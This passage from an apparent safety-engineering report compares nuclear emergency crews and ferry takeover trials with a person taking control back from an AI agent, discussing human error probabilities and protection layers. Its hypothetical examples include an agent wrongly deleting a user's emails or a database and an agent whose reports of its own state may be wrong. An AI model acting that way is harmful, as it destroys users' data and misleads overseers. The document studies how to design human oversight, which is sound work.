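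*Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) suggests that people typically need 2 to 10 minutes to understand an unexpected situation and act. The 10-minute figure comes from a guideline that an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour, or one every 10 minutes. The 2-minute figure is how long the very experienced pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River took to decide what to do.

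Neither figure is a measured minimum. In the ferry experiment, everyone given 60 seconds took over in time, but they had only one kind of problem to expect and a simple way to resolve it. For an unfamiliar fault in a complicated plant, a few minutes seems a sensible lower limit to design for.

Highly automated reactors would need HRA for such faults, but there is little existing work to draw on. In *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026) looked for studies of very small reactors published between 2020 and 2025 and found eight that analysed human error quantitatively. Only one used a formal HRA method, SPAR-H, and it did not adjust the nominal values for the conditions. The data behind IDHEAS-ECA come mostly from conventional plants.

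They then used invented data to estimate how uncertain a human error probability (HEP) becomes when few observations support it. In their three examples, the 95th percentile of the HEP was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th, and they expect a ratio of 5 to 10 where a condition has fewer than three observations. Nobody in the study took over control from an AI or any other automated system.

Even that range may be too narrow. For a condition with no data, the calculation assumes that the weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 5, so its 95th percentile is 4 times its 5th. But IDHEAS-ECA has weights as high as 20, and a range of 1 to 20 would give a ratio of almost 10 for the weight alone. The more serious doubt is whether observations from conventional plants apply to automated ones, as the calculation also assumes.

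### Handback and FLEX side by side

The table compares a FLEX crew with the ferry operators and with a person who has to take over from an AI agent in an unforeseen situation.

| | FLEX crew | Ferry operators | Unforeseen handback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The power fails, and the declaration of an ELAP starts the work | A request on the screen in some tests | Possibly none |
| Time | About an hour to decide, then hours for the work | 20 or 60 seconds | Anything from seconds to days |
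| Practice | Every few years, on the actual equipment | A short session just before the test | Possibly none for this task |
| Knowledge of the system's state | Instruments, while the batteries last | A live view of the canal traffic and the ferry's own speed | Whatever the agent recorded or reports, which may be wrong |
| Defined action | Written steps | Take control and avoid two boats | None in advance |
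| Defined success | Portable power arrives before the batteries run flat | No collision, or a minimum distance | Often unclear, especially if some damage is permanent |

Handback is easier than a FLEX deployment in some respects. The person usually sits at a desk and needs only a button or a keyboard, whereas a FLEX crew may have to tow a generator through floodwater. The HEPs for transporting and connecting equipment therefore have no counterpart in most handbacks. The closest match in FLEX is the decision to declare an ELAP, when the crew must accept that the normal system is not coming back. The NRC's panel expected crews to wait in the hope that power would return, and a person watching an AI system make mistakes could be just as tempted to wait for it to recover.

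Success is the hardest item to define for an agent. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes between interrupting an agent, which pauses it, and taking over its work. In both cases, the designer must decide whether the agent should stop at once, finish its current step, or undo recent ones. An analyst who counts "the agent stopped" as success would miss a half-completed payment.

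The questions HRA analysts ask about FLEX are also useful for the inbox agent. An analyst could ask what would alert the user, how many emails the agent would delete each minute, which controls work from which locations, and how much loss counts as failure. "The user fails to stop the agent within one minute of the first wrong deletion" is a proper human failure event, and a researcher could run trials to estimate its HEP.

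Most of the performance-influencing factors, including time, workload, training and the quality of information, matter in both settings. The effect of unclear information is particularly consistent. Most analysts' HEPs for declaring an ELAP rose from about 0.001 to between 0.016 and 0.10 when the return of power became uncertain, and collisions in the driving study rose from 6 percent to as much as 52 percent when the warning was missing. However, the HEPs are judgements, the collisions were simulated, and a missing warning is not quite the same as an ambiguous one.

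HEPs for nuclear emergency actions don't apply to handbacks from an AI system. The HEP of 0.0011 for declaring an ELAP, for example, assumes a trained crew, a clear procedure and an hour to decide. The ferry results don't apply to other handbacks either, since the share of late takeovers went from 0 to 1 when conditions changed within a single experiment. For the same reason, averaging all the published takeover studies would not give a usable HEP for an AI system that none of them had tested.

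### Can the risk be acceptable anyway?

Engineers at the consultancy Mott MacDonald argue in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) that a plant can use a high level of automation if the risk of transferring control between machine and human is acceptable. They regard the transfer as a major hazard. At the US plant Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, an incomplete switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod let the reactor's power rise rapidly within about 40 seconds.

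They propose four steps:

1. Analyse the hazard to find out what could make a transfer go wrong.
2. Apply established good practice to those causes.
3. Add safety margins and independent layers of protection, to allow for causes that the analysis has missed.
4. If necessary, use a PRA to show that the remaining risk is tolerable.

Only the last step might need a human error probability. British law requires a plant's operator to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and the operator can often show that it has done so without calculating a probability.

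The first step produces a list of specific failures. For example, the AI system may request help too late, the person may take over before understanding the state of the plant, or the person may keep watching for a warning sign that has already appeared. Designers can work on all of these failures without knowing how often they occur.

However, many of the failures on the list involve "fallback triggers", the conditions under which control must pass between the person and the machine. Somebody has to define these beforehand, so they work best for expected problems. Mascherona and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover unforeseen behaviour by the AI, and they have not yet applied it to a real case. They suggest automated reactor start-up as the first case.

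The third step is the best way to handle unforeseen events, because extra protection can limit the risk even when nobody knows the HEP. Suppose an AI controller unexpectedly hands back control once a year, and a separate automatic shutdown fails one time in 10,000. An accident then happens once in 10,000 years if the person always fails, and once in 100,000 years if the person fails one time in ten. A regulator who can accept one accident in 10,000 years doesn't need to know how often the person fails.

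This works for a reactor because a shutdown system can bring it to a reasonably safe state, provided that something then keeps it cool. An agent deleting a database has no equivalent unless someone has kept a separate copy that the agent can't reach.

A human backup must also be independent of the fault it is meant to handle. On Flight 302, one faulty sensor set off MCAS, corrupted the captain's display and triggered the device that shook the control column. The pilots were the backup for MCAS, but the fault that required them to intervene also gave them false information.
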